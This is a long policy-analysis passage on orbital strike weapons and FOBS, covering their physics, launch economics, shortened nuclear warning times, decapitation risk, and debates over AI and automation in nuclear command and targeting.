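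RAND calculated that a 10-tonne tungsten ball entering the atmosphere at 11 km/s hits the ground at 3.7 km/s, with 11 percent of its energy left. An 80-tonne ball entering at the same speed hits at 6.5 km/s. An object with the long, narrow shape of a missile warhead is about a hundred times better at keeping its speed than a ball of the same weight.

Much of the lost energy becomes heat. The heating increases with the density of the air and with the cube of the speed, so a weapon that reaches the lower atmosphere at twice the speed must withstand eight times the heating. Even a tungsten nose tends to wear away unevenly, and a lopsided rod generates lift, which can carry it well away from its target.

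For these reasons RAND wanted kinetic weapons to come in steeply, within about 30 degrees of vertical. This is very hard from low orbit. Dropping a weapon onto a target directly below would mean cancelling almost all of its sideways speed, which takes about as big a push as launching an ICBM. President Eisenhower's scientific advisers said in 1958 that "a satellite cannot simply drop a bomb." RAND's solution was to use much higher orbits, where weapons move more slowly and can fall more steeply but take an hour or more to arrive. The popular picture of a rod that waits in low orbit, arrives within minutes and strikes almost vertically combines the advantages of different orbits.

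### Guidance and moving targets

Air in front of a re-entering body gets so hot that it turns into plasma, a gas of electrically charged particles. Plasma blocks radio waves, so for part of the descent the weapon can't receive satellite navigation signals or new orders, and a radar in its nose can't detect anything outside. The weapon can still steer by inertial navigation, which calculates its position from onboard measurements of changes in speed and direction. This is accurate enough to hit a building if the weapon's position data was exact when the blackout began.

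A ship moving at 30 knots covers about 2.5 km during the 2.7-minute descent that Wright and Fetter calculated, and more than 40 km during a slow descent of 46 minutes. Other satellites can follow the ship and send the weapon corrections before the blackout, and RAND thought this might make large ships vulnerable. But a ship can still move about 300 metres in the last 20 seconds, nearly the length of an aircraft carrier.

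Vernon accepts that hitting moving ships is "still no easy feat". He suggests a guided canister that releases a spray of small rods just above the reach of the ship's defences. Some would probably hit, and he hopes they would disable the ship. But small rods lose more of their speed to the air than large ones, and most would land in the sea.

The other answer is for the weapon to slow down first, as PODS might, and release an ordinary guided munition that can look for its own target. RAND thought an anti-tank munition delivered this way would work as well as one dropped from an aircraft. But the slower approach gives the defender more time to fire missiles at it.

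### How long the descent takes

A small deorbit burn uses little fuel, but the weapon takes longer to come down. Harris and Toomey consider a weapon orbiting at 500 km. Slowing it by 126 metres per second lowers the far side of its orbit to 75 km. The weapon reaches that point 46 minutes after the burn, and atmospheric drag can then pull it out of orbit.

The fuel for a faster descent adds up quickly because the rocket has to push its own unburned fuel as well as the weapon. The rule is

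starting mass / final mass = e^(Δv / c)

where Δv is the change in velocity, c is the speed of the rocket's exhaust and e is about 2.718. For their 200 kg warhead, Wright and Fetter assume an exhaust speed of 2.75 km/s. Their masses include the rocket's structure. The mass in the first row comes from the rule alone.

| Height of orbit | Change in velocity | Time to come down | Mass of warhead and rocket |
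|---|---|---|---|
| 500 km | 0.13 km/s | 46 minutes to reach the air | about 210 kg |
| 400 km | 1.5 km/s | 4.9 minutes | 370 kg |
| 400 km | 2.0 km/s | 3.7 minutes | 460 kg |
| 400 km | 2.5 km/s | 3.0 minutes | 560 kg |
| 200 km | 1.5 km/s | 2.7 minutes | 370 kg |

Shortening the descent from 46 minutes to about five makes the whole weapon roughly 75 percent heavier, and cutting another two minutes adds half as much again. But RAND found that a weapon in a very high orbit could cut its descent time by 40 to 50 percent with little extra fuel.

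The descent times of a few minutes apply only to targets directly on the weapon's track. A weapon 400 km up that can change its velocity by 2.5 km/s could make 1.5 km/s of that change sideways. It would then take 7.6 minutes to descend and land at most about 680 km from its original track.

A strike takes longer than the descent alone because the weapon must first reach the right point in its orbit. With a gentle burn, the impact point is always about half an orbit ahead, so a weapon that has just passed that point must travel almost a full orbit before starting down. Harris and Toomey therefore put the delay at 46 to 92 minutes, excluding the final passage through the atmosphere. They estimate that a ground-launched hypersonic weapon based within range could hit the same target in less than an hour.

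### How many weapons have to be in orbit

The absentee ratio is the number of weapons in orbit for each one within reach of a target at a given moment. Simple geometry gives a first estimate.

Suppose a weapon can hit anything within a distance d of the point beneath it. On a globe of radius R, that area is a round cap, and its edge lies at an angle θ = d/R from its centre, as measured at the middle of the Earth. The cap has an area of 2πR²(1 − cos θ), and the whole globe has an area of 4πR². One weapon therefore covers a fraction (1 − cos θ)/2 of the Earth. If the weapons are spread evenly, the number needed to have one in range on average is

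N = 2 / (1 − cos θ)

With a reach of 3,000 km, θ is 0.471 radians, or 27 degrees, and N is about 18. To strike 20 targets at once, the owner needs about 370.

| Reach | Weapons in orbit for one in range | Weapons in orbit for a salvo of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 163 | about 3,250 |
| 2,000 km | 41 | about 820 |
| 3,000 km | 18 | about 370 |
| 5,000 km | 7 | about 140 |

An orbital weapon needs more time or more fuel to reach more distant targets, so the top of the table roughly describes a force built to strike quickly, and the bottom describes one that can take longer.

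The formula leaves out several factors, most of which increase the number of weapons needed. N weapons keep one in range only on average. If 18 weapons were scattered at random, none would be in range more than a third of the time. Careful spacing fills many of these gaps but not all, because the circular areas that weapons can reach must overlap to cover the globe. Some weapons will also have failed by the time anyone needs them.

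The round cap overstates the area a weapon can reach. A weapon needs almost no extra velocity to hit places ahead of it along its orbit, but turning that orbit far enough to hit something 3,000 km to the side takes about 3.5 km/s, so the area it can reach is really a long strip. But owners don't need to cover the whole Earth evenly. They can choose orbits in which the weapons spend more time near the latitudes they care about, which reduces the number of weapons needed.

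RAND's more detailed estimates fit this pattern. RAND estimates that five or six conventional weapons are needed in orbit for each one within reach of a target, assuming an orbit 500 km up and about half an hour from order to impact. In the formula, that ratio corresponds to a reach of about 5,600 km. RAND also examined an Air Force claim that weapons could arrive 12 minutes after an order. That would take 40 to 150 satellites for each one in range, which corresponds to a reach of only 1,000 to 2,000 km.

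Kinetic rods require a larger constellation because they have to come down steeply. RAND's ratio is in the mid-60s at an altitude of 4,000 km and in the mid-30s at 8,000 km, with a response time of about an hour in both cases. At 32,000 km the ratio falls to about five, but a rod takes two or three hours to arrive. A country interested in only one hemisphere could use elliptical orbits that keep the rods above it for longer, with a ratio of four to eight.

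The limiting case is geostationary orbit, 35,800 km up, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator. A weapon there would always be in position, but Harris and Toomey calculate that it would take 4.1 hours to fall, long enough for a ship to leave the area or people to evacuate a building.

### Launch prices and Starship

Hochberg's figure of about $1,500 per kilogram for today's cheapest launches also appears in *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought. Forethought was studying whether computers in orbit could ever be profitable, but its launch estimates apply to any cargo. It estimated what Starship would cost to fly if each rocket takes $90 million to build. If SpaceX discarded the whole rocket after each flight, the cost would be about $475 per kilogram. If it recovered only the booster, the large first stage, and used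 it ten times, the cost would be about $228. Flying both stages ten times would lower it to $93, 25 times to $51 and 100 times to $19. Fuel and ground work alone cost roughly $10 to $13 per kilogram, so Musk's goal of $10 leaves almost nothing to cover the cost of building the rocket.

Starship made progress towards this on 28 September 2026, when it reached orbit for the first time, on its 14th flight. Boyle (2026), in *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight*, reports that it completed nearly two orbits, fewer than planned, and released working Starlink communications satellites. One of the booster's 33 engines and one of the upper stage's six shut down early.

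On 13 November SpaceX planned to recover both stages of a Starship from a single flight, but for safety reasons it diverted the booster from the launch tower to the sea, according to Boyle's *SpaceX Launches Starship But Passes Up Booster Catch for Safety's Sake* (2026). The next day the tower's arms caught the upper stage after 22.5 hours in flight, according to Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026). SpaceX had caught boosters on three earlier flights, but it has never caught both stages on the same mission.

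The lower prices depend on flying the same upper stage repeatedly without much repair. Its heat shield has to survive temperatures above 1,400°C on each flight, and Musk has called making a reusable one the "biggest remaining problem". SpaceX's smaller Falcon rockets return only their boosters, which never reach orbital speed. Those boosters typically fly about 15 times, and the record is 33. Ten flights for each Starship looks plausible within a few years, but a hundred is speculative.

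Forethought's figures are also costs, not prices. SpaceX can charge its customers more than it spends, especially while no rival comes close.

### The price of a salvo

Harris and Toomey's one-tonne weapon needs 1.76 tonnes of fuel to reach targets well to the side of its orbit. Three tonnes is a reasonable allowance for the weapon, its fuel, electronics and a power supply. A force of 370 would then weigh about 1,110 tonnes, which would take eight Starship launches carrying up to 150 tonnes each.

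| Launch cost per kg | Launching all 370 | Launch cost per weapon | Launch cost per target in a first salvo of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 (today) | $1.7 billion | $4.5 million | $83 million |
| $475 (Starship, thrown away) | $530 million | $1.4 million | $26 million |
| $93 (both stages fly 10 times) | $103 million | $280,000 | $5.2 million |
| $51 (25 times) | $57 million | $150,000 | $2.8 million |
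| $19 (100 times) | $21 million | $57,000 | $1.1 million |

The last two columns differ because of the absentee ratio. To hit 20 targets in the first hour, the owner needs all 370 weapons in orbit and has to pay for the 350 that are out of range. In a longer war, those 350 will come within range in turn, and the cost per weapon becomes the fairer measure.

A Tomahawk costs $1.87 million, according to the Pentagon figure that Harris and Toomey use. In a first salvo, the launch cost alone for each weapon fired exceeds that unless launch prices fall below about $34 per kilogram. In a war long enough to use every weapon, the threshold is about $620 per kilogram, which Starship could beat even if SpaceX discarded the rocket after every flight.

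Harris and Toomey concluded in 2022 that orbital weapons were "prohibitively expensive", which now looks like too strong a claim about launch costs. Per kilogram of TNT equivalent, they put the cost at $23,800 for a weapon in geostationary orbit and $4,156 for a Tomahawk. They thought low orbit was more cost-effective because a Falcon 9 could carry three weapons there and only two to geostationary orbit. By their own measure, low orbit is worse, at about $30,000, because a weapon strikes with less energy from there. At a launch price of $93 per kilogram, however, the low-orbit figure falls to roughly $400, a tenth of the Tomahawk's. Their comparison favors the orbital weapon because it compares the price of a complete missile with the price of the launch alone, leaving out the weapon itself.

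Bombers are harder to beat on cost. Vernon puts the running cost of delivering bombs to East Asia by B-52 at $50 per kilogram. Starship might put weight into orbit for the same price if each rocket flew 25 times. But an orbital weapon needs three tonnes in orbit for each tonne that comes down, so its cost would be about $150 per kilogram delivered. That is still slightly below the per-kilogram cost of a B-2 mission, so cheap launch could make orbital weapons competitive with stealth bombers before they compete with ordinary ones.

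### What cheap launch leaves to pay for

The cost of each weapon includes a heat shield, guidance, a rocket that will fire reliably after years in the cold, and a radio link that an enemy can't imitate. Vernon imagines a guided round for about $100,000, so 370 of them would cost $37 million. At the price of a Tomahawk, they would cost $690 million, or about $35 million for each target in the first salvo. Launching them at $93 per kilogram would account for only an eighth of the total.

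The higher price seems more accurate. Vernon is thinking of the guidance kit of an ordinary bomb, which has to work for only about a minute. Mass production and heavier, simpler parts would help lower the price.

The owner also has to replace orbital weapons regularly, whereas a missile in a silo can stay in service for decades. Satellites in low orbit slowly lose altitude, and Forethought assumes a working life of five years, like that of Starlink satellites. Keeping 370 weapons in orbit for 20 years would therefore mean buying four sets, which would cost $2.8 billion at Tomahawk prices, excluding launch.

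Forethought also assumes that a data centre in orbit would lose about 9 percent of its computing power each year, because nobody can replace broken parts. Weapons have simpler electronics and might fail less often. If they failed at the same rate, only about 230 of the 370 would still work after five years, enough for a salvo of 12 or 13.

Long-range ballistic missiles, which are about as quick, cost tens of millions of dollars each. An orbital force with Tomahawk-priced weapons and $93 launches would cost a similar amount in its first salvo, about $40 million per target. If a war lasted long enough to use all 370 weapons, the cost would drop to a little over $2 million per target, far less than the missiles. By then, though, bombers and ships could have arrived with cheaper weapons.

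Orbital weapons make the most economic sense for a country that has no bombers or ships within reach, expects to strike many targets over several days and can buy launches at Starship's lower prices. They make the least economic sense for a small, sudden strike on a few targets, which is the use that advocates of speed discuss most.

### What a FOBS gives up

A FOBS has no absentee ratio, but it pays in payload instead.

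A FOBS loses more payload relative to a ballistic missile when the target is nearer. A ballistic missile can carry more over a shorter distance, but a FOBS must reach the same orbital speed wherever the target is, so its payload stays the same. In Wright and Fetter's example, the FOBS payload is 57 percent of the ballistic one at 10,000 km and only 45 percent at 7,500 km.

The braking rocket turns a 200 kg warhead into a package of 250 to 370 kg, depending on the burn, so the missile can carry only one or two warheads instead of four. Each warhead delivered by FOBS therefore uses two to four times as much of a missile's capacity.

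If China's projected 60 FOBS were all of this size, they would carry 60 to 120 warheads, whereas the same missiles on ballistic paths could carry 240. China's larger missiles could lift more, but the proportions would be similar. A nuclear state might accept that loss to get under American interceptors. The loss is much harder to justify for a conventional strike, because the whole missile would deliver about 280 to 410 kg, less than the warhead of a single Tomahawk.

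## Warning time and attacks on national command

A FOBS carries a smaller payload than a ballistic missile but arrives about ten minutes sooner. The lost warning time hardly matters to a submarine at sea, whose crew can fire back days later, but it could matter a great deal to a president, who has to learn of the attack, decide how to respond and perhaps evacuate.

### From launch to decision

American warning starts with infrared satellites, which detect a rocket's hot exhaust within about a minute of launch. Analysts then work out where the rocket came from, what type it is and how it is climbing. Four minutes after launch, warning teams must report how confident they are that a nuclear missile is heading for North America. These teams work at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command, and at US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. If the teams' confidence is medium or high,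 officers call the president and whichever advisers they can reach. During this time, ground radars cannot yet detect the warheads, which are still below the horizon.

Wright and Fetter assign times to the steps in this sequence, using a timeline by the late Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who campaigned against keeping nuclear forces on alert.

| Event | Minutes after a ballistic missile launch | Minutes after a FOBS launch |
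|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the rocket | 1 | 1 |
| Warning teams report their confidence | 4 | 4 |
| Officers reach the president and advisers | 4 to 9 | 4 to 9 |
| Strategic Command briefs the president | 9 to 10 | 9 to 10 |
| Radars confirm the attack | 10 | 15 |
| Deorbit burn | none | 17 to 18 |
| Warheads explode | 30 | 20 |

The times in the FOBS column apply if analysts recognise the rocket, because they have seen it tested or have other intelligence about it. In that case, the president hears of the attack as early as with any other missile. The flight is only a third shorter, but the time left after radar confirmation falls from 20 minutes to five.

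The United States wants two kinds of sensor, working on different physical principles, to agree before it treats an attack as certain, a requirement officers call "dual phenomenology". Under current doctrine, the president can launch the silo missiles before they are hit only if both satellites and radars have detected the attack. By most public accounts, the crews need a few minutes to launch after an order, so the president would have to decide almost as soon as the radars detected the attack. The targets would still be unknown at that point, because the deorbit burn ends only about two minutes before impact.

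Wright and Fetter doubt that this would tempt an attacker. The president would still have time to order a response, and in a crisis officials might already have agreed on one or moved a successor to safety. An attacker could not count on preventing retaliation. But a president with five minutes instead of 20 is more likely to make a terrible mistake.

### Submarines close to shore

American leaders have lived with shorter warning than this for decades. From about 1970, Soviet submarines patrolled off both American coasts with missiles that could fly 2,400 km or more. In a March 2005 test, an American Trident II submarine missile reportedly flew 2,200 km on a flattened path in 11 to 12 minutes. If officers took the usual four to nine minutes to reach the president during such a flight, two to eight minutes would remain before impact.

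A FOBS that analysts recognise at launch therefore takes longer to arrive than a missile from a submarine near the United States, a threat that already exists. The FOBS has one advantage, because a submarine has to expose itself to American anti-submarine forces to get that close, as Wright and Fetter note. This matters more to China, whose submarines are noisy, than to Russia.

### A launch that looks routine

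Missile-warning satellites also detect every rocket that carries a satellite. In 2025 the United States launched 193 space rockets, China 93 and Russia 17, together more than twice as many as in 2020. Analysts can usually classify these launches within minutes using the launch site, the type of rocket, the way it climbs and the advance warning to air traffic.

The worst case in Wright and Fetter's analysis is a FOBS that analysts mistake for one of these ordinary missions. The first sign of attack would then be the deorbit burn, with impact four to nine minutes later. Analysts would have even less warning if they took the burn for a routine change of orbit, because the attack would not be clear until tracking showed that the object was coming down.

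| Attack | First sign of it | Time from first sign to impact |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile from Russia or China | Launch | about 29 minutes |
| FOBS that analysts recognise | Launch | about 19 minutes |
| Submarine missile from 2,200 km away | Launch | 10 to 11 minutes |
| FOBS that analysts take for a satellite | Deorbit burn | 4 to 9 minutes |

With four to nine minutes' warning, the president and other leaders probably could not escape. They might not have time to hold a conference call, and might not even learn of the attack before it arrived.

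Wright and Fetter still consider such an attack extremely risky for the attacker. One or two rockets can carry only a limited number of warheads, and a sudden series of launches would arouse suspicion. Governments usually announce space launches at least two days ahead, so it is hard to arrange a surprise within hours as a crisis worsens. The attacker might also be relying on warheads it had never tested in these conditions. Stationing warheads in orbit beforehand would avoid the last-minute launch, but spies might discover them.

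For these reasons, they expect a government to consider a decapitation strike only in the direst circumstances, when it already believes that an American nuclear attack is likely. Some simple algebra shows why. Let p be the chance, in the rival's view, that the United States is about to strike anyway, and let q be the chance that killing American leaders would prevent retaliation. Assume that an American first strike and American retaliation would do the same damage, D. Waiting then costs the rival pD on average, and attacking costs (1 − q)D. Attacking looks better only if

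p + q > 1

If a decapitation strike has a 30 percent chance of working, a rival has to be more than 70 percent sure that it is about to be hit for the strike to make sense. In normal times, the rival would put the probability of an imminent attack close to zero, so even a strike with a 90 percent chance of working makes no sense. In a severe enough crisis, a weapon much less likely to work might look attractive.

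The same weapon can raise q and lower p. After China's 2021 test, Good Authority's *What did China test in space, exactly, and why?* (2021) pointed out that a low orbit cuts warning time, which raises q. It also argued that the system could make China more confident in its ability to retaliate. If Chinese leaders think this makes an American first strike less likely, p falls.

### Would killing the leaders prevent retaliation?

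The attacker would have to kill the president and everyone who could take over. The American line of succession after the president has 18 people in it. If an attacker had a 90 percent chance of killing each one, independently of the others, its chance of killing all 18 would be only about 15 percent. But the chances are far from independent, because most of the 18 work within a few kilometres of one another. One of them stays away when the president addresses Congress so that a single attack there cannot kill the whole line.

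Wright and Fetter suggest building on this custom. In a crisis, the United States could move a successor to a secure place, brief them on response plans, and adopt procedures to convince an adversary that someone with launch authority would survive. Stopping decapitation attacks is also a priority for Golden Dome, but these steps would cost very little compared with missile defence.

A survivor also needs a way to give the order. From 1961 to 1990, the US Air Force kept a command aircraft in the air at all times, but its successors normally wait on the ground, where a strike without warning could destroy them before they take off. Keeping one in the air during a crisis would remove much of that weakness.

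A handful of warheads aimed at command posts would leave hundreds of missiles in their silos and the submarines on patrol unharmed, so the attack would succeed only if nobody could send a valid launch order. Governments have found several ways to keep retaliation possible after such an attack. Each British prime minister writes a letter of instructions that stays locked in a safe on every missile submarine, for the captain to open if the government has been destroyed. According to Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave military commanders authority to launch nuclear weapons in various circumstances. Delegating this authority makes attacking national command much less useful, but it also lets more people start a nuclear war, including by mistake.

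Because governments keep many of these arrangements secret, an attacker can't estimate q with any confidence. An attacker might settle for less than complete success, though. Wright and Fetter note that a strike on the leadership could delay or reduce retaliation even if it did not prevent it. An hour's delay would give ordinary missiles time to reach the American silos, although the submarines could still fire whenever an order came.

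Russia and China would have reason to share the American worry about decapitation if American or European weapons passed overhead several times a day. A conventional weapon accurate enough to hit one building could kill the leaders inside it.

### Harmless launches that look like attacks

Short warning times also make false alarms harder to correct. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. It looked to Russian radar operators like a Trident missile launched from a submarine, perhaps carrying a single warhead meant to blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes, the Russians could see that the rocket was not heading for their territory, and it came down near Spitsbergen,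 in the Arctic.

Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message never reached the radar crews. Some specialists on Russian forces doubt that Yeltsin came close to ordering a strike, and Russia's relations with the United States were unusually good at the time. Even so, the incident shows that announcing a launch is not enough if the announcement doesn't reach the people monitoring the radar.

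An earlier false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when relations were much worse. A Soviet warning system showed American missiles on the way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a computer error and did not report it as an attack. He later explained that the system had shown only five missiles, and that he didn't think anyone would start a nuclear war with five. That reasoning was sound in 1983, but an officer who knew that a rival had FOBS could not rely on it, because a decapitation strike might consist of only a few warheads.

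More frequent launches give warning systems more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a country watches 300 foreign launches a year, roughly as many as Russia had to watch in 2025, and its analysts mistake one harmless launch in 10,000 for an attack. It would have a false alarm about once every 33 years. If launches increased tenfold and the error rate stayed the same, it would have one about every three years.

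How leaders should react to an alarm depends on how likely they thought an attack was beforehand. If the chance of a real attack in an ordinary year is one in 1,000, about 97 percent of the alarms in this example would be false. If a crisis makes leaders believe there is a 10 percent chance of attack in a month with 25 launches to watch, an identical alarm would seem about 98 percent likely to be real. If they have overestimated the chance of attack, the 98 percent figure is also too high, and they would have little chance to discover the error in the four to nine minutes available to decide.

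Conventional weapons in orbit would add another source of alarms, because their owner would have to bring old ones down. If a force of 370 weapons each lasted five years, about 74 would leave orbit each year, or more than one a week. For every 10,000 munitions in an arsenal like Hochberg's, five or six would come down every day. The owner could announce each disposal and aim for an empty stretch of ocean, but a rival would still routinely see real weapons fall from orbit. Its officers would either be constantly on edge or get used to the disposals, in which case they might miss an attack.

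A conventional weapon that descended as gently as a cargo capsule might be hard to tell from one, but governments would have time to telephone each other. A fast descent would need a much larger burn, which would be harder to confuse with a cargo flight, but governments would have almost no time to ask about it.

### How short warning creates pressure to automate

A state whose leaders may not live long enough to order retaliation can arrange for it to happen without them. The Soviet Union did something close to this with a system called Perimeter, better known as Dead Hand. Schwartz and Horowitz, political scientists at Carnegie Mellon and the University of Pennsylvania, describe how it worked. Once someone switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found one, it checked whether it could still communicate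 with the leadership. If it couldn't, it passed launch authority to a fairly junior officer in a protected bunker, who still had to make the final decision but had very little reason to wait.

In late 1983 the United States began stationing Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Soviet leaders believed these could hit command bunkers around Moscow in less than ten minutes, which made Dead Hand look more necessary. The missiles can't have been the original reason for the system, because work on it had begun in the 1970s. By most accounts it entered service in 1985.

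Dead Hand can reduce the pressure to launch on warning. A leader who is sure that retaliation will happen even if the leadership is killed doesn't have to launch because of a radar report, and can wait to see whether any warheads arrive. But the system could set off a mistaken retaliation if its sensors are wrong, or if an accident at a nuclear site coincides with a communications failure.

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argued in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that countries would be most willing to accept the risks of automation if they feared losing their second-strike forces. By that reasoning, a government that sees orbital weapons overhead and suspects that AI is helping a rival find its missiles has two reasons to automate. The United States has less need to automate than China or North Korea because of its submarines.

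But Americans have proposed it too. Schwartz and Horowitz set out what they call the optimist and pessimist arguments about nuclear automation. The optimist argument starts with warning time, and here they cite a 2019 article by Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who thought that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles left so little time that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI. Such a system would help ensure retaliation even after a successful first strike, and so help deter one.

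Other optimists want AI mainly for early warning. Software can process far more sensor data in a few minutes than people can, so it might detect attacks they would miss and rule out false alarms that would fool them. It could also search for weaknesses in a country's own command system and help verify arms control agreements. Nearly all of these writers, including most of the optimists, still want people to decide whether to launch.

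The pessimists reply that automated systems fail, and that nobody has data from a real nuclear war to train them on. A program's output can also reflect its makers' fears. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Its operators fed it selected information that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggression. The program's bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise.

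People can also trust a machine too much (automation bias), and an officer in Petrov's position might accept what the screen shows. Machines may act too fast for anyone to correct them, as in the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes. Hacking is another danger. In one set of war games that Schwartz and Horowitz cite, players could exploit a flaw in their opponent's nuclear command network, and in one scenario between 11 and 21 percent of the groups with this ability chose to launch a nuclear attack.

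The pessimists have the better case on launch decisions, but early warning is less clear-cut. Horowitz and colleagues judged in 2019 that machine learning was too immature to work without human control in nuclear operations. AI systems are much more capable now, but they still have too few real attacks to learn from, and an adversary could still deceive them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a US advocacy group, worries most about errors that look convincing, because people can't see how an AI system reached its conclusion and so can't easily check it.

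AI may also save less time than its supporters hope. In the American warning sequence, analysts take about three minutes to classify a launch, so even software that did this instantly would save only that much. Reaching the president and advisers can take another five minutes and deliberation up to seven, and no software can make a radar detect objects beyond the horizon. Three extra minutes would help against a FOBS that analysts had mistaken for a satellite, but the greater difficulty in that case is noticing the mistake.

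A government might also automate nuclear launches to frighten its opponents. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when carrying it out would be suicidal, but fear of dying wouldn't stop a machine from launching. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in survey experiments with British Members of Parliament and two samples of the British public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warned NATO countries not to help Estonia in certain ways. Each participant was randomly assigned a vague threat, an explicit nuclear threat that people would carry out, or an explicit nuclear threat backed by an automated launch system.

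Explicit threats of both kinds were more believable than vague ones, and made people more willing to give in. Automation had some additional effect in all three samples, but the results were inconsistent. An automated threat could also backfire. Compared with a vague threat, it made the public see Russia as more dangerous and support higher military spending. The public also thought an accidental launch was more likely under automation than under human control, but the MPs did not. Survey answers are weak evidence of what ministers would do in a real crisis, and a government would have to find a way to prove that its automated system was switched on. Still, the experiments suggest that leaders might want such a system for reasons other than short warning time.

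### Promises to keep humans in control

Several nuclear powers say that they will not let machines decide whether to use nuclear weapons. According to The News International, a Pakistani newspaper, State Department official Paul Dean said in 2024 that the United States had made a "clear and strong commitment" to human control, as had Britain and France, and asked China and Russia to match it. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) records that Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" that November.

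The Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, finds a "broad but loose consensus" that humans should stay in the loop in decisions to use nuclear weapons (*“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*). All five countries that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including Russia, have affirmed this principle in some form, though their wording varies. India and Pakistan have made similar statements.

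None of this is a binding promise. Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania centre that Horowitz directs, notes in *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) that governments have found it easy to disavow algorithms that launch weapons on their own, but have not formally committed to renouncing them.

They have also resisted a broader rule. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems. According to the UN's summary, it demanded that countries maintain "human control and oversight" over all parts of those systems, including those that use AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that an earlier committee vote was 115 to 8 in favour, with 44 abstentions, and that the United States and Russia were opposed. RSIS (2026) notes that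 every nuclear-armed state either abstained on the final resolution or voted against it, so China did not support it either.

According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”*, having a human in the loop has historically meant that people check the information from the warning system, deal with technical faults and decide whether to launch. The promise that Biden and Xi made covers only the decision to launch. A government could keep that promise while software did all the checking, and the president would then have a few minutes to decide based on a conclusion that nobody had examined. Petrov, who had no authority to launch anything, prevented a possible disaster by checking the information.

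The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, because governments haven't agreed on definitions or a way to hold each other to it. It proposes a formal commitment to human control and technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. It also recommends that the nuclear powers move away from plans for prompt retaliation. That change would do the most to address short warning times, since a president who doesn't plan to fire within minutes has less need of a machine's help.

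The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) reports that American and Chinese experts, working unofficially, made a proposal in September that builds on what Biden and Xi agreed. The experts worry that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network and leave Washington or Beijing only minutes to judge whether the other government was responsible.

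Official talks may follow. On 19 November 2026, Xi, President Donald Trump and President Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They repeated the formula that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed in 1985. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), their statement set out no steps for limiting arsenals or managing the risks. After November 2023, American and Chinese officials did not meet to discuss nuclear arms control until this year, when they met quietly about alleged Chinese nuclear tests.

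## What AI changes in finding targets and controlling weapons

Governments have promised to keep humans in control of the order to use a nuclear weapon, but AI could change most of what happens before then: how easily a country finds its rival's hidden missiles, how many weapons it can direct at once, how much it can trust its software and networks, and how soon a new weapon enters service.

### Finding mobile launchers

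Russia and China carry some of their long-range missiles on large trucks. In a crisis, crews drive the trucks out of their garrisons and hide them, so an attacker has to search an enormous area.

Satellite cameras give the clearest pictures, but only in daylight and without cloud. Synthetic aperture radar sends radio pulses and combines the echoes it collects along its orbit into an image, so it works at night and through cloud. Aircraft and other satellites detect radio signals. Each method produces many mistakes when used alone, because ordinary trucks often resemble missile launchers.

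AI can help by combining, or "fusing", the different kinds of data. Suppose one heavy vehicle in 1,000 is a launcher, and a launcher is 50 times as likely as an ordinary truck to produce a certain radar image. A vehicle that produces the image has only about a 5 percent chance of being a launcher. If it also gives off a radio signal that is 50 times as likely to come from a launcher, the chance rises to 71 percent. A third clue of the same strength raises it to 99 percent. An analyst could work this out for one truck, but doing it every few minutes for every truck in a large country would require software.

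Even Winter-Levy and Lalwani agree that the task suits AI. In their interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Winter-Levy said the United States probably already collects more data than its analysts can process. China also parades its launchers through Beijing, so pictures for training the software are easy to find.

A better search leaves a smaller area to attack. In most unclassified models, according to Winter-Levy, the attacker uses nuclear warheads to bombard the whole area where a launcher might be. A launcher truck driving at 40 km/h can be anywhere within 40t km of its last known position after t hours. If one warhead destroys any truck within 3 km, the attacker needs at least (40t / 3)² warheads.

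| Time from last sighting to impact | Area the truck could be in | Warheads needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 35 km² | 2 |
| 10 minutes | 140 km² | 5 |
| 30 minutes | 1,260 km² | 45 |
| 60 minutes | 5,030 km² | 178 |

The time in the table includes the weapon's flight. A ballistic missile that takes 30 minutes needs 45 warheads for each launcher, even if a satellite saw the launcher just as the missile was fired, unless someone can correct the missile's course on the way. A weapon that comes down from orbit in five minutes needs two. Roads and rivers would limit where the launcher could go and reduce all these numbers, but fast weapons would still make good sensors much more useful.

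The orbital weapons have to be near their targets, though. The earlier estimate was 163 weapons in orbit for each one within 1,000 km of a target, so attacking 100 launchers in one region with two warheads each would take more than 30,000 weapons.

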